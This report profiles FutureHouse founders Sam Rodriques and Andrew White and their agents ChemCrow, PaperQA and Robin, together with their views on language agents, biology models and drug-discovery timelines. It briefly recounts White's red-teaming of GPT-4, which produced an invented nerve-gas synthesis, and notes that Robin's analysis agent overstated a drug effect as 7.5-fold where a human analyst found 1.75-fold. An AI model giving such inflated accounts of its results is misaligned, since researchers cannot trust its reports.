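# What FutureHouse founders Sam Rodriques and Andrew White say about building AI scientists

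## The founders, their aims and the interviews

FutureHouse is a nonprofit research laboratory in San Francisco. Sam Rodriques and Andrew White founded it in 2023 with money from Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. They wanted to build what they call an AI scientist, a computer system that forms hypotheses, plans experiments, analyses the results and revises its ideas. Rodriques became chief executive and White head of science. In November 2025 they spun part of the work out into a company, Edison Scientific, which they also run. They explained their plans in interviews and podcasts between 2023 and 2025, and their explanations sometimes differed.

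### Sam Rodriques

Rodriques trained as a theoretical physicist. According to the Hertz Foundation's *Samuel Rodriques*, he worked on quantum entanglement at Haverford College and then took a doctorate in physics at MIT. He moved towards biology because he felt physics had too few unsolved problems left, according to Freethink's 2024 interview *Can we automate science?*

At MIT, Rodriques joined the laboratory of the neuroscientist Ed Boyden and invented tools. Harvard Medical School's *Postdoctoral Fellowships, Applied Biotechnology @ Francis Crick Institute* (2020) lists three of them. Slide-seq measures which genes are active at different locations in a tissue. RNA Timestamps estimates when a cell made a given RNA molecule, and Implosion Fabrication builds very small structures by making them large in a gel and then shrinking the gel. In January 2021 he opened the Applied Biotechnology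 Laboratory at the Francis Crick Institute in London, according to the Allen Institute's *Sam Rodriques*. He kept his post there well into the FutureHouse years, and wrote in April 2025 that he had just had his last day.

Rodriques also helped to invent the focused research organisation (FRO), which is independent of any university, works on a single problem and is structured like a startup. Boyden's students and staff kept running into brain-mapping projects that were too big for one university group and too unprofitable for a company, according to MIT (2025), and Rodriques wrote the last chapter of his 2019 thesis about the problem. In *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine*, Rodriques and Adam Marblestone (2020) urged the next US administration to create FROs. Marblestone now leads Convergent Research, a nonprofit that has launched ten of them,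 including one that maps the wiring of the brain and one that develops Lean, a programming language for checking mathematical proofs.

### Andrew White

White came to the same project from chemistry and computing. He did his doctorate at the University of Washington in molecular dynamics, the computer simulation of how molecules move. In Latent Space's *Automating Science* (2026), a podcast, he recalled working in a group of about nineteen experimenters and two people doing simulations. He had trouble connecting the two kinds of work because a model of ten thousand atoms was never going to represent a human body. As a postdoc, he worked on ways to fit complicated simulations to a few measurements. He then set up a group at the University of Rochester to study peptides, which are short chains of amino acids.

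White took up machine learning during a sabbatical in Los Angeles in 2019. When he returned, he taught a course on it and wrote a textbook, *Deep Learning for Molecules and Materials*. He also began testing OpenAI's early code-writing model on chemistry problems, and the company noticed him through an article he wrote about the results. In August 2022, about seven months before the release of GPT-4, OpenAI asked him to look for ways people might misuse the model in chemistry.

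White's opinion of the model rose, fell and rose again. He said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Automating Scientific Discovery, with Andrew White, Head of Science at Future House* that he asked it how to make nerve gas and got a convincing list of steps. When he drew the structures and traced the atoms from one step to the next, he found that the model had invented the chemistry. By early November he had decided that it was only a pleasant incremental improvement, but he changed his mind a few weeks later after connecting it to outside software. The University of Rochester's *Faculty Member is Helping Former Google CEO* (2023) describes him as an associate professor on leave; he resigned his tenure in June 2025.

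### Language agents and ChemCrow

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. A language agent is a language model that works in steps and can call tools, such as a calculator, a search engine or a chemistry program. In *Meet the Humans Building AI Scientists*, an interview that the magazine Asimov Press published in March 2025, White explained the difference with birds. Critics had called language models parrots, which repeat what they have heard. White compared agents to crows, which solve puzzles with tools, because he had seen that models with tools gave much more accurate answers. FutureHouse has named most of its agents after birds, though White admitted that he and his colleagues had worked out part of this reasoning after the fact.

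The first of these agents was ChemCrow, which White built with colleagues in Rochester and Switzerland before FutureHouse existed. In *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a list of eighteen tools with a description of each, and instructed it to work in a fixed cycle. The model first writes a *thought*, which reviews the task so far and plans the next step. It then writes an *action*, which is the name of a tool, followed by the input for that tool. The model then stops generating text, and an ordinary program runs the tool. The program returns the result to the model as an *observation*, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer.

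ChemCrow was asked to plan and carry out the synthesis of an insect repellent. It searched for a suitable compound, chose DEET, converted the name into a machine-readable structure, called a program that plans reactions and sent the procedure to an IBM robotic laboratory. Such procedures often fail the robot's checks, for instance because they specify too little solvent. ChemCrow read the error messages and corrected the procedure until it passed. It made three known catalysts in the same way. In a further trial, people set the target and did the laboratory work, and ChemCrow proposed a new light-absorbing molecule. The molecule's absorption peaked at 336 nanometres, compared with a target of 369.

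Bran and colleagues also compared ChemCrow with plain GPT-4 on tasks they had drawn up with chemists. Expert chemists preferred ChemCrow, most clearly on the harder tasks. GPT-4 did better on easy tasks that it could answer from memory. The synthesis of DEET was one of these, so the best-known demonstration is better evidence that ChemCrow can run a procedure on a robot than that it can plan one. As a grader, GPT-4 rated its own fluent but often wrong answers above ChemCrow's. The paper calls ChemCrow one of the first chemistry agents to act on the physical world and cites a similar system from the same months. Later accounts, including MIT's, omit "one of" and credit White with the first language agent for science.

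### How FutureHouse began

The founders give different accounts of how the idea began. In MIT's *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2025), Rodriques traces the entire idea to an impression he formed during his doctorate that even if scientists already had all the information needed to explain the brain, they would not know it, because nobody has time to read all the papers and nobody could assemble them into one theory. According to the article, he saw a way forward when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and he met White around that time. He told Duoto that he first started thinking about an AI scientist slightly earlier, around September 2022. He said he began by sorting tasks into those that are easy for people, such as flipping burgers, and those he saw as easy for machines, such as proving theorems.

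In December 2024, White told The Cognitive Revolution that FutureHouse was Rodriques's brainchild but that its subject was White's idea. He said Rodriques had a plan for a new sort of research organisation and was considering microscopy, DNA sequencing or the brain as its topic. White, who had just finished ChemCrow, told him to build it around automating science instead, and the two then took the proposal to Schmidt. White gave Latent Space a slightly different account in January 2026, saying that he had suggested AI agents for science and that Rodriques, who likes lofty ambitions, had raised the goal to automating science altogether.

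These stories do not quite fit together, because Rodriques had been thinking about an AI scientist since September 2022 and did not need someone to suggest one the following spring. But he could have considered the idea for months without committing an institution to it, and White's recollection concerns the institution. By April 2023 Rodriques was writing about AI and biology. Semafor, a news site that broke the story of the new laboratory that August, quotes him as arguing that researchers from both fields had to work together under one roof. Semafor itself describes Schmidt as the instigator, who had "hired" both men for an organisation modelled on OpenAI. The launch announcement supports White on whose project it was. In *Announcing FutureHouse*, Rodriques (2023) presents White as joining as head of science and thanks another colleague, Tony Kulesa, for helping to build the organisation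 from the very beginning. White appears as a co-founder in the later interviews.

### The mission of 2023

The announcement, published on 1 November 2023, set a ten-year mission to build "semi-autonomous" AIs for research, which would do much of the work while people set the question and took part. White says Rodriques now regrets the ten-year timeframe. According to the announcement, research is held back by a shortage of human effort. A single experiment can test tens of thousands of hypotheses, but no biologist has time to think up that many or to read the thousands of papers that appear every day. Rodriques hoped that within the decade an AI scientist would let each researcher do ten or a hundred times as many experiments and analyses.

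Rodriques said they started with biology because of its benefits to medicine, food and climate. White's reasons, a year later, were more practical. Biologists have standard methods for making almost any protein, and on The Cognitive Revolution he said the gene for a short one costs about $25, whereas in chemistry every new molecule can be its own project. Ideas in biology are therefore cheap to test, and he thought biologists would never run out of unexplained genes and proteins. He saw physics as the opposite, with expensive data and a search for a few simple laws.

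The plan rested on three hypotheses. The first was that people could already build every key component of an AI scientist, because scientific knowledge is written down in language and language models had arrived, though Rodriques did not claim that anyone had built them yet. FutureHouse kept a "Challenge Book" of tasks for an AI scientist, from designing the short strands of DNA needed to copy a gene to explaining why one cell in a dataset does not group with the others. He reported that no existing system could do even the simplest of them, but cited ChemCrow as evidence that this would soon change. In Endpoints News' *Backed by ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt, a new nonprofit*, he described a habit similar to keeping the Challenge Book, which was writing down any chore that an AI ought to be doing for you.

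The second hypothesis was that human scientists must take part. Science has no rules or way of winning for a program to learn from, as Go and StarCraft do, so Rodriques treated working scientists as the closest thing to a standard of truth and put a wet lab, a laboratory for physical experiments, inside FutureHouse.

The third and most ambitious was that an AI scientist would be a key step towards "more capable and better-aligned general intelligences", meaning AI systems with broad abilities that also act as people intend. On capability, Rodriques argued that scientific reasoning means forming a model of the world and correcting it under uncertainty, which is central to human thought, and that so much of biology is unknown that a system cannot succeed by memorising the answers. The announcement gives no argument for better alignment, and a system could become excellent at revising its beliefs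 about cells without its aims improving.

### How far FutureHouse is an FRO

White has described FutureHouse as "basically like an FRO", and some of his interviewers call it one outright. When Duoto told the founders that it was not, Rodriques answered that it is in the main respect, because it takes on a project that is too large for a university and that nobody could do as a for-profit. FutureHouse is also connected to FROs through its board, which includes Marblestone and Tom Kalil, the former White House official who helped promote the FRO idea.

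FutureHouse's funding terms differ from those in the original FRO proposal, which gave each organization five years of funding and a set of milestones. Rodriques said this was partly to make the idea acceptable to certain funders. In 2023 nobody could write sensible milestones for an AI scientist, because nobody knew what would happen, so FutureHouse took money without the five-year limit. White said the funding was on the scale of an FRO, between $20 million and $50 million, and called the project a moonshot. After five years, he said, the founders might know only whether it was possible, and would then have to raise more money or have something to sell. In the Federation of American Scientists interview *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, Rodriques has since said that three or seven years are also fine if an FRO's mission needs them.

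FutureHouse kept the model's focus on a single goal. White thinks a nonprofit needs such a goal more than a company does, since a company can at least judge a purchase or a new hire by profit. He contrasted FutureHouse with the Arc Institute, another new research organisation, where he believed senior scientists mostly follow their own ideas.

### The interviews

The interviews vary in how closely they record the founders' words. White's first long podcast interview, with The Cognitive Revolution, has a full transcript. The nearest equivalent for Rodriques is Hard Fork's *Where Is All the A.I.-Driven Scientific Progress?* (2025), but its transcript is machine-generated and misspells both his name and that of Kosmos, the AI scientist he was there to discuss. Freethink and Asimov Press edited their conversations with Rodriques, so the wording is partly theirs.

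Other sources offer less detail. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google CEO Schmidt Bets AI Will Shake Up Scientific Research* (2023) reports interviews with Schmidt and officials of the laboratory. Rodriques's remark in Chemistry World's *Future House wants to build an AI biologist* repeats the launch announcement word for word. Foresight Institute's *Sam Rodriques* (2025) is a fourteen-minute conference talk from 2024, published in March 2025. This report relies on summaries for two of White's podcast appearances. The summary of The Existential Hope Podcast's *Andrew White on Building an AI Scientist to Automate Discovery* (2025) is the show's own notes, which refer readers to a transcript on its website. The summary of his appearance on the Pauling Principle podcast is from an outside source, Live Forever Club's *Building an AI Scientist*.

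| Date | Interview | Speaker | Chief subject | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | Bloomberg Law | Rodriques, Schmidt | Plans for the new laboratory | News report |
| November 2023 | Endpoints News | Rodriques | AI as a laboratory assistant | News report |
| November 2023 | Chemistry World | Rodriques | From ChemCrow to an AI biologist | News report |
| Late 2024 | Freethink | Rodriques | What AI scientists will do, and when | Edited interview |
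| 5 December 2024 | The Cognitive Revolution | White | GPT-4, biology and FutureHouse's agents | Full transcript |
| 14 March 2025 | Foresight Institute | Rodriques | AI for scientific progress | Talk; description only |
| 19 March 2025 | Asimov Press (Duoto) | Both | Agents, data and laboratory robots | Edited interview |
| 30 June 2025 | MIT | Rodriques | Origins of FutureHouse and its public platform | Article with quotations |
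| 10 September 2025 | The Existential Hope Podcast | White | Agents, benchmarks and scientific publishing | Summary |
| 2025, by October | The Pauling Principle (Live Forever Club) | White | AI in chemistry, and its risks | Outside summary |
| 26 December 2025 | Hard Fork | Rodriques | Kosmos, hype and the limits on curing disease | Machine transcript |

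## Why they chose language agents over biology foundation models

A biology foundation model is a large model trained on biological data, such as DNA, proteins or measurements of cells, instead of on text. Some groups hope to build a virtual cell this way, a model that predicts how a cell will respond to a drug or a genetic change. FutureHouse built language agents instead. White told Latent Space that this choice let FutureHouse skip many steps, because other groups thought they had to build a foundation model first. Rodriques defends the choice by arguing about what discoveries are, while White points to the record of earlier attempts.

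### The argument from natural language

In *AI Needs Natural Language to Give Structure to Biology*, a January 2025 essay for the biotechnology newsletter Timmerman Report, Rodriques points out that machine learning works best on structured data. Each foundation model therefore has a fixed kind of input and output. A protein model takes in a protein sequence and produces another. A virtual cell takes in the state of a cell and a chemical, and produces a new state.

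Discoveries in biology have no such fixed form. One of his examples, from a recent issue of *Science* or *Nature*, concerns learning in mice. When certain neurons are active, they make a long RNA that does not code for protein. This RNA changes how chromatin, the package of DNA and proteins in the nucleus, folds. The new folding switches on genes that let neurons change their connections, and without the RNA the mice fail at some kinds of learning.

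Rodriques accepts that a foundation model might pick out the RNA, but he doubts that it could connect the RNA to the folding. A protein model can't represent an RNA that makes no protein, and a DNA model works with the sequence, which stays the same when chromatin refolds. A virtual cell might predict that the genes switch on, but it predicts cell states, and neither the RNA refolding the chromatin nor a mouse failing to learn is a cell state.

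Rodriques argues that even a model covering both RNA levels and the shape of the genome could not represent another discovery from the same journals, that mouse melanoma cells release a fatty molecule that stops one kind of immune cell from activating another. He worries that every discovery may need its own representation, unless someone models the whole organism atom by atom. Natural language, which people developed to express anything they can think of, is the only medium he knows of that is structured enough for machine learning and flexible enough for all of biology.

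He still expects models trained on language together with proteins, DNA and gene activity to be extremely productive, as long as the structured data do not limit the ideas the models can express. In June 2025 he told MIT that FutureHouse's agents now needed access to the protein and DNA models that others had built.

White reached a similar view through chemistry. He told Latent Space that papers, code and measurements have only language in common, because people invent new words when the old ones fail. He thinks one could keep adding more exact representations without end. A drawing of atoms and bonds works for many molecules but not for ferrocene, whose iron atom has no ordinary bonds to draw, and benzene needs a description of its electrons as well. He would count equations and written codes for molecules as language. He said his opinion might not be fully correct, but he holds it because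 strong opinions have taken him further than keeping his options open.

The weak point in the argument is that being able to state a discovery doesn't mean being able to make one. Language can express thousands of false findings as easily as the finding about the mice. Also, a virtual cell that correctly predicted which drug would help a patient would be valuable even if it couldn't explain why.

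### White's argument from track record

White's case against foundation models draws more on history. On The Cognitive Revolution in December 2024, host Nathan Labenz asked him about Evo, a model trained on DNA. White replied that the idea was older than Evo, and that companies such as Recursion and Insitro had already tried to combine data on drugs, gene activity and pictures of cells in one large model that was supposed to reveal new drug targets. Before them, the Human Genome Project and then large searches for genes linked to disease had raised similar hopes. White said all of these ideas had sounded good but failed. He expected genetic models to help with tasks such as working out how genes regulate one another, but to be "one more tool in the toolbox" rather than the key to curing disease.

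Labenz objected that people could have said the same about neural networks, which disappointed for decades until they had enough data and computing power. White agreed that Labenz might have a point. A drug takes about seven years to get from a proposed mechanism to the mid-stage trials that show whether it works. Insitro had taken about seven years to bring the first drug of its own close to human testing, and White believed that the drugs Recursion then had in trials had come from other companies. A company with a good model can also fail because it picked the wrong disease target. White said that the foundation-model companies might therefore all have been right, and that nobody would know for thirty years.

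This concession greatly weakens the argument from the companies' track record. If the tests take longer than the companies have existed, we can learn little about the models from a lack of cures. Slow testing is still a reason for a small nonprofit to work on something it can test sooner.

### How an agent reads: PaperQA

FutureHouse began with the scientific literature, where an agent's answers are quick to check. Before FutureHouse existed, White wrote the first version of PaperQA, an agent that answers questions from papers. Most systems of this kind find passages that resemble the question and pass them directly to a language model. White told The Cognitive Revolution that this often fails because irrelevant text easily distracts the models. For example, a model asked how many patients in one trial received a placebo may answer from the methods section of a different trial.

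PaperQA adds a step between the search and the answer:

1. The agent searches for papers several times with different keywords, using the full text where it can.
2. A language model reads each promising passage separately, summarises what it says about the question and scores its relevance.
3. The program ranks the summaries and keeps the best. White said that cutting 75 sources to 10 works better than cutting 25 to 15.
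4. A language model answers from the remaining summaries and cites its sources. If the evidence is too thin, the agent can go back and search again.

The extra reading made PaperQA slow and expensive. Answering a question took a minute or two instead of a few seconds, and in 2024 it cost between 15 cents and a dollar. White accepted this because he wanted the best possible answers first.

To measure progress, FutureHouse wrote LitQA, a set of about 250 hard questions about research papers. White told Duoto in March 2025 that people scored about 67% and FutureHouse's latest models scored 90%. FutureHouse paid biologists with PhD-level training to answer the questions and gave them an incentive to do well. In January 2023, PaperQA was about half as good as people. Its score almost doubled in a year because of better text extraction and better access to free papers, without any breakthrough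 in the algorithm.

White added that LitQA is closer to trivia than to real science. For example, a question in his slides *Automating Scientific Discovery at Scale* (White, 2026) asks what percentage of fruit flies with a particular mutation complete their development, and offers six figures to choose from. Finding the right figure among millions of papers is useful, but somebody has already made the discovery.

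WikiCrow was a broader test, in which PaperQA was used to write an encyclopedia article on almost every human protein-coding gene, with five PaperQA runs for each article. White put the total at about 18,000 articles, whereas Wikipedia covered about 2,500 of the genes. Rodriques told Freethink that PhD students and postdocs compared the articles with Wikipedia's on the same topics and found more errors, on average, in Wikipedia's. WikiCrow therefore summarised what is known more accurately than people had, but it was not designed to find anything new.

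### The case for biology models

Supporters of virtual cells can reply to Rodriques that people wrote all the text that language models learn from, so it contains only what people have noticed and put into words. James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, makes this point in the Big Brains podcast episode *Are we making AI too human?* He argues that language models have no new senses, and that the most useful partners for scientists would perceive things across scales that people cannot experience. Measurements of millions of cells are data at such scales. Labenz similarly suggested to White that a model like Evo may already have learned biology that nobody knows, and that researchers could look inside it to find out what.

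Foundation models also don't have to stay as narrow as the ones Rodriques describes. In *Building an AI Polymath*, the astrophysicist Ho (2026) argues for a single model that takes in many types of data from across the natural sciences. If it worked, such a model would weaken the objection that every discovery needs its own representation.

The best evidence for genome models is that they can design working genomes. In September 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported that they had used Evo models to write complete genomes for a virus that infects bacteria. They tested about three hundred designs, and sixteen produced working viruses. No one can write a working genome by reasoning in English about what each letter should be. But this was a design task, with the goal and the form of the answer fixed in advance, and Rodriques had said from the start that foundation models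 would be good at designing proteins.

Predicting how cells respond has gone less well. In a 2025 *Nature Methods* paper, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested how well five foundation models and two other deep-learning models predict changes in gene activity when an experimenter alters one or two genes. None of the seven beat simple methods. For pairs of genes, the simplest method added up the effects of altering each gene alone. The Arc Institute has since reported better results from State, a model trained with data from more than a hundred million altered cells, so the failure may partly reflect a shortage of the right data. Even so, the comparison supports White's caution better than his list of companies does, because it tests the models themselves rather than whether a drug succeeded.

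The strongest result for biology models in 2025 came from C2S-Scale, a hybrid that Google and Yale released in October. It is a language model trained on both ordinary text and cell data. Its developers turn each cell into a "sentence" by listing the names of its genes from most to least active. They used the model to predict which of more than 4,000 drugs would make tumour cells more visible to the immune system, but only where a weak immune signal was already present. The model identified silmitasertib, which nobody had reported to have this effect. In laboratory tests on human cells, the drug and the signal together increased the display of the relevant molecules by about half.

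C2S-Scale is the kind of combined model that Rodriques had said would be productive. It also shows that predicting how a drug will change a cell's state, a form of prediction he considered too narrow, can lead to a new finding when people ask a good question.

FutureHouse has moved towards combining the two. In June 2025 it released ether0, a language model that it trained to work with molecular structures while reasoning in English. White's slides describe an agent that designs proteins by calling five existing deep-learning models. The request can be as short as "design 92 binders for PD-L1", a protein that tumours use to hold off the immune system. By 2026, the founders were betting that language agents should direct the work and use biology models as tools.

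### Robin as the test

Robin was FutureHouse's first attempt to take agents through a whole cycle of research. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness with few treatments. Robin combines three agents. Crow and Falcon, which are based on PaperQA2, write short and long literature reports, and Finch analyses data. People still did a good deal of the work:

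| Stage | What Robin did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Reviewed 151 papers, proposed ten disease mechanisms and ranked ways to test them | Named the disease |
| Drugs | Reviewed about 400 papers, then proposed and ranked 30 candidates | Compared sample hypotheses to guide the ranking; chose the top five for testing |
| Experiment | Outlined a test on retinal cells | Worked out the protocol, changed one of the materials and did the laboratory work |
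| Analysis | Measured each drug's effect | Wrote Finch's instructions and repeated the analysis as a check |
| Follow-up | Proposed an RNA experiment and more drugs | Ran the experiment, prepared the RNA data and tested ten more drugs |

Robin's strategy was to help the cells behind the retina clear away debris, a process called phagocytosis. In the first round, Y-27632, a laboratory compound that blocks the enzyme ROCK, increased phagocytosis. In the second round, the best result came from ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

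The size of the effect is uncertain. Finch calculated that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, while a human analyst using the same data got 1.75-fold. Ghareeb and colleagues describe only one difference in method, a correction for background signal, which they say was minimal, so it cannot explain a gap that large. Both analyses found an increase, but 1.75-fold is a much more modest discovery. The team also used ripasudil at five times the concentration of Y-27632, and they acknowledge that a proper comparison needs more doses.

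Robin also made fewer choices of its own than the word "agent" suggests. It called its tools in nearly the same order every time, so the team replaced the agent in charge with a fixed program. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* that the intellectual framework was "entirely AI-driven", which is too strong a claim because Finch depended heavily on instructions from specialists.

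Critics mostly questioned how novel the hypothesis was. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, says in Tran's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that anyone in the field would have known it was meaningful. Researchers had already proposed ROCK blockers for other retinal diseases, including wet macular degeneration. In *A Human Retinal Pigment Epithelium-Based Screening Platform*, Schreiter, Vafia and colleagues (2020) had screened for drugs that increase phagocytosis in the same kind of cell. Robin's own search had found a paper showing that Y-27632 does this in cells from human donors.

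FutureHouse replied that, to its knowledge, nobody had proposed ROCK blockers for the dry form. White later told Latent Space about a master's thesis from around 2012 that seemed to do so on page 38. He suspected that "dry" was a typo for "wet" but conceded that there might be one earlier example. He had told Tran that people could debate how obvious the idea was but that it would help patients in the end, which has not yet been shown. Robin connected published facts that few people had put together, the kind of work Rodriques had said an AI scientist should be good at.

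*Nature* published the work on 19 May 2026, alongside a paper on a similar system, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist. In an announcement updated that day, Rodriques and colleagues say the published version adds tests in primary human retinal cells and describes a second candidate, KL001, which acts on the cells' daily rhythm. They believe nobody had proposed KL001 for the disease before. According to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials, and both systems are assistants that always work with a scientist.

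### How many different ideas a model has

An agent also needs good ideas to test. Rodriques told Freethink in 2024 that language models were not yet good at coming up with ideas, but that they would surpass people because they can try so many. He imagined a model in Einstein's time producing 100,000 ideas, one of which might have been that the speed of light is the same for every observer. If the model could analyse them all, it would find that this one worked. By March 2025 he was more confident, and told Duoto that the models were already exceptionally good at generating hypotheses.

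White says that a model asked for 100 explanations gives about four distinct ones. Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford found something similar when they had a model propose research projects in computer science. Brown writes in a blog post, *The Novelty Problem*, that the model produced 4,000 ideas on each topic, of which only 200, or 5%, were distinct. At that rate, Rodriques's 100,000 ideas would include 5,000 distinct ones. The true number would probably be much lower, because the share of new ideas kept falling as the model went on. These figures come from older models and simple requests for more ideas, so they do not set a permanent limit.

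To force variety, FutureHouse experimented with "tiling trees", a method from Rodriques's doctoral adviser Ed Boyden. The user divides the possible approaches to a goal into branches that do not overlap, then divides each branch again. White told Latent Space that this produced some nonsensical hypotheses that would have wasted a lot of laboratory time. He now thinks language models can discard most of the bad ones about as well as an expert, and that searches of the literature and existing data can remove more.

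White agrees with Rodriques that trying many ideas is the easiest way for AI to beat people, and says this was the theory behind Robin. He doubts that anyone can tell which idea will succeed just by reading a list of them. When FutureHouse asked eye specialists to judge Robin's hypotheses, they roughly agreed on the top ten, but their favourite was not the one that succeeded in the lab. Variety therefore matters more, because a good idea can only be found by experiment if it is already on the list.

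Neither Robin nor C2S-Scale was compared with another approach on the same problem. To decide between the approaches, someone would have to give several teams the same disease, data and number of laboratory tests. One team would use a language agent without any biology model, another a cell model without the literature, and a third both, while a group of specialists made their own choices. If the agent did as well alone as it did with the cell model, Rodriques would be right that success depends mostly on language. If the cell model found effective drugs whose mechanisms appear nowhere in the literature, and the agent missed them, he would be wrong. Robin's laboratory tests took about four weeks, so it is practical to run this comparison in cells now, but finding out which drugs help patients would take years.

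## What slows science down, and when AI scientists will arrive

When Rodriques launched FutureHouse in 2023, he stressed that people had too little time to think up hypotheses and read papers. A year later he told Freethink that science had slowed this century partly because there is now too much knowledge to sift. White argued similarly in his April 2026 slides that sequencing a person's genome costs about $200, so data pile up faster than people can interpret them.

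Even in 2023, Rodriques listed human effort alongside data and computing power as limits on science. In later interviews, he and White talked more about two obstacles that faster reading does not remove: the need for laboratory measurements and the time it takes to test drugs in people.

### Why White thinks biology needs measurement

White told The Cognitive Revolution in December 2024 that no model, however intelligent, would suddenly work out how to cure cancer. He thinks measurement limits progress in biology, so extra intelligence may help less than many good hypotheses and a quick way to test them.

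His main reason is that simulations repeatedly turn out to need finer detail. A protein's crystal structure shows one frozen shape, but in a cell the protein moves between many shapes. Cells also attach small chemical groups to it, which change how it behaves. A chain of water molecules may carry protons to where the protein's chemistry happens, and an accurate model has to include that too.

Simulations of whole cells have the same problem. D. E. Shaw Research, a New York company, designed its own chips to simulate how the atoms in proteins move. White said one could draw a chart showing such simulations reaching the compartments of a cell by 2030 and a whole cell by 2050. But these simulations leave out chemical reactions, which make up much of what a cell does. Researchers then added approximate reactions and found that protons move through water by a quantum effect that the approximation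 misses.

White's other reason is cost. Accurately computing whether a small molecule will bind to a protein cost $10 to $15, while making and testing the molecule cost about $20, and perhaps as little as $5 for some proteins. Experiments are this cheap because suppliers now list tens of billions of molecules that they are fairly sure they can make. White said that computing might still become the better option, but that he had not worked out the answer.

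The price comparison covers one of the cheapest experiments in drug discovery. Later in a project, by White's own figures, a chemist who costs $100,000 a year makes about 20 molecules a week, which works out to roughly $100 per molecule. A clinical trial can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. An imperfect prediction is worth much more when the experiment is that expensive, so a comparison based on cheap binding tests is weak evidence about the value of computation in the later stages.

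### AlphaFold and mathematics

White had underestimated computation before. According to Latent Space, he had expected protein folding to require special machines that would process about one protein a day. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold then predicted protein structures on an ordinary graphics processor.

AlphaFold supports part of White's argument, because it learned from well over a hundred thousand structures measured in laboratories over several decades. But it also shows that a model can answer a useful question without including every detail, since it predicts a protein's shape without following each proton through the water. White's argument therefore works better against simulating a whole cell than against a model that answers one question from plenty of data. He replied that many proteins have no fixed shape for AlphaFold to predict, and that such models mostly reduce the number of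 experiments.

Mathematics has no such limit, and White thought in 2024 that people might one day set a system to work on mathematics and receive a batch of theorems every quarter. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) describes in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* how an internal OpenAI model refuted Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

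In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) explains the difference much as White does. A program can check a mathematical answer at almost no cost, but each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

### Clinical trials and quick cures

White estimates that getting from a proposed mechanism to mid-stage trials takes seven years, the longest of several delays. A test on a protein is quick, but cells need time to grow, and studying ageing in mice means waiting for the mice to get old. By the time a drug's results arrive, the people who started the project have usually moved on.

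He said the most important bottleneck in drug discovery is the time it takes to enrol the first patient, and joked that anyone who wanted to save the world should work on better online adverts for trials. But he guessed this delay at about 60 days, only 2% of seven years. He also wanted the US Food and Drug Administration, once it has approved a drug, to publish the safety data that the company filed before testing it in people. Such data are expensive to collect and would help to train models.

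Rodriques made the fullest case against quick cures on Hard Fork in December 2025. The hosts asked him about leaders of AI companies who expect AI to cure all or most diseases within a decade or two. "A decade is crazy," he said. He argued that even if someone already had a drug that completely stopped ageing between 25 and 65, nobody would know for five or ten years, because people in that age range do not visibly age from one year to the next.

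Rodriques said clinical trials would be slow even without regulation. A company has to make enough of the drug at a purity that is safe for people, find doctors and willing patients, give them the drug and wait. Some diseases have few patients. Researchers can already cure a huge number of diseases in mice, where experiments are easy to run. He also doubted that even infinite intelligence could work out a cure for Alzheimer's from what people know now, because some of the necessary facts are missing.

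He still thought AI would help a great deal, because existing data contain many discoveries that nobody has had time to find, and because AI could help companies plan their trials much better. A failed trial can take as long as a successful one, so choosing better drugs to test would speed up medicine even if no trial became shorter. He thought a huge leap forward within thirty years was plausible, but he didn't promise that every disease would be curable.

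Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is more optimistic. In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into the five to ten years after very powerful systems arrive. In their interview, Labenz told White that the essay attributes most progress in biology to a few widely useful techniques. White agreed that standard techniques make biology a good field to automate.

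Amodei accepts that trials take time, but argues they are slow largely because most drugs work only weakly. A drug with a large effect can win approval quickly, as the Covid vaccines did. Rodriques's ageing drug is a counterexample, since even a perfect one would take years to show its effect. Amodei's argument suits diseases where a vaccine can be shown to work within months, while Rodriques's suits diseases like dementia, where testing a preventive treatment takes longer.

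Rodriques told Hard Fork that he could be wrong if biomarkers replaced full trials. A biomarker is a measurement, such as a blood test, that shows early whether a treatment is working. AI might well find good ones, but to show that a biomarker predicts health years later, researchers need to follow patients for those years or have existing records that cover them.

### What "semi-autonomous" means

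FutureHouse set out in 2023 to build "semi-autonomous" AIs, and Labenz asked White why they would not be fully autonomous. White said a fully autonomous scientist would need its own robotic laboratory, and he was "pretty bearish" on laboratory robots because so many companies had tried to automate physical work and had difficulty. FutureHouse uses ordinary robot arms and liquid handlers, but it decided not to make building better ones part of its mission. White said he would happily buy the robots if someone else solved the problem.

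He also doubted that within ten years anyone could tell a system to explore the metagenome (the mixed genetic material of organisms in places such as soil and seawater) and come back a year later to find everything interesting labelled. He expected people to name a disease and a group of patients, then work through the possible mechanisms, targets and drugs with the system.

Labenz pointed out that an AI could order experiments from a laboratory and have people carry them out. White agreed that this could work, and thought it mattered little whether such a system was called autonomous or semi-autonomous. The distinction matters more than he allowed, because a system directs the research if people only follow its instructions in the laboratory, but people are still doing a large part of the science if they choose the question, prepare the data and decide which results are worth pursuing.

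### Robots in the laboratory

In 2024 Rodriques told Freethink that within five years there could be robots that use existing equipment, for example by holding a pipette or loading plates into a centrifuge. He was much less hopeful about robots that could pick up a mouse, anaesthetise it and inject a vein in its tail.

He is interested in humanoid robots because he wants to automate basic research, most of which consists of experiments that people do once. He told Duoto that a factory making 100,000 cars can use machines that each do one job, but someone building a first car needs a workshop. He therefore wants general-purpose robots that can work in a normal laboratory.

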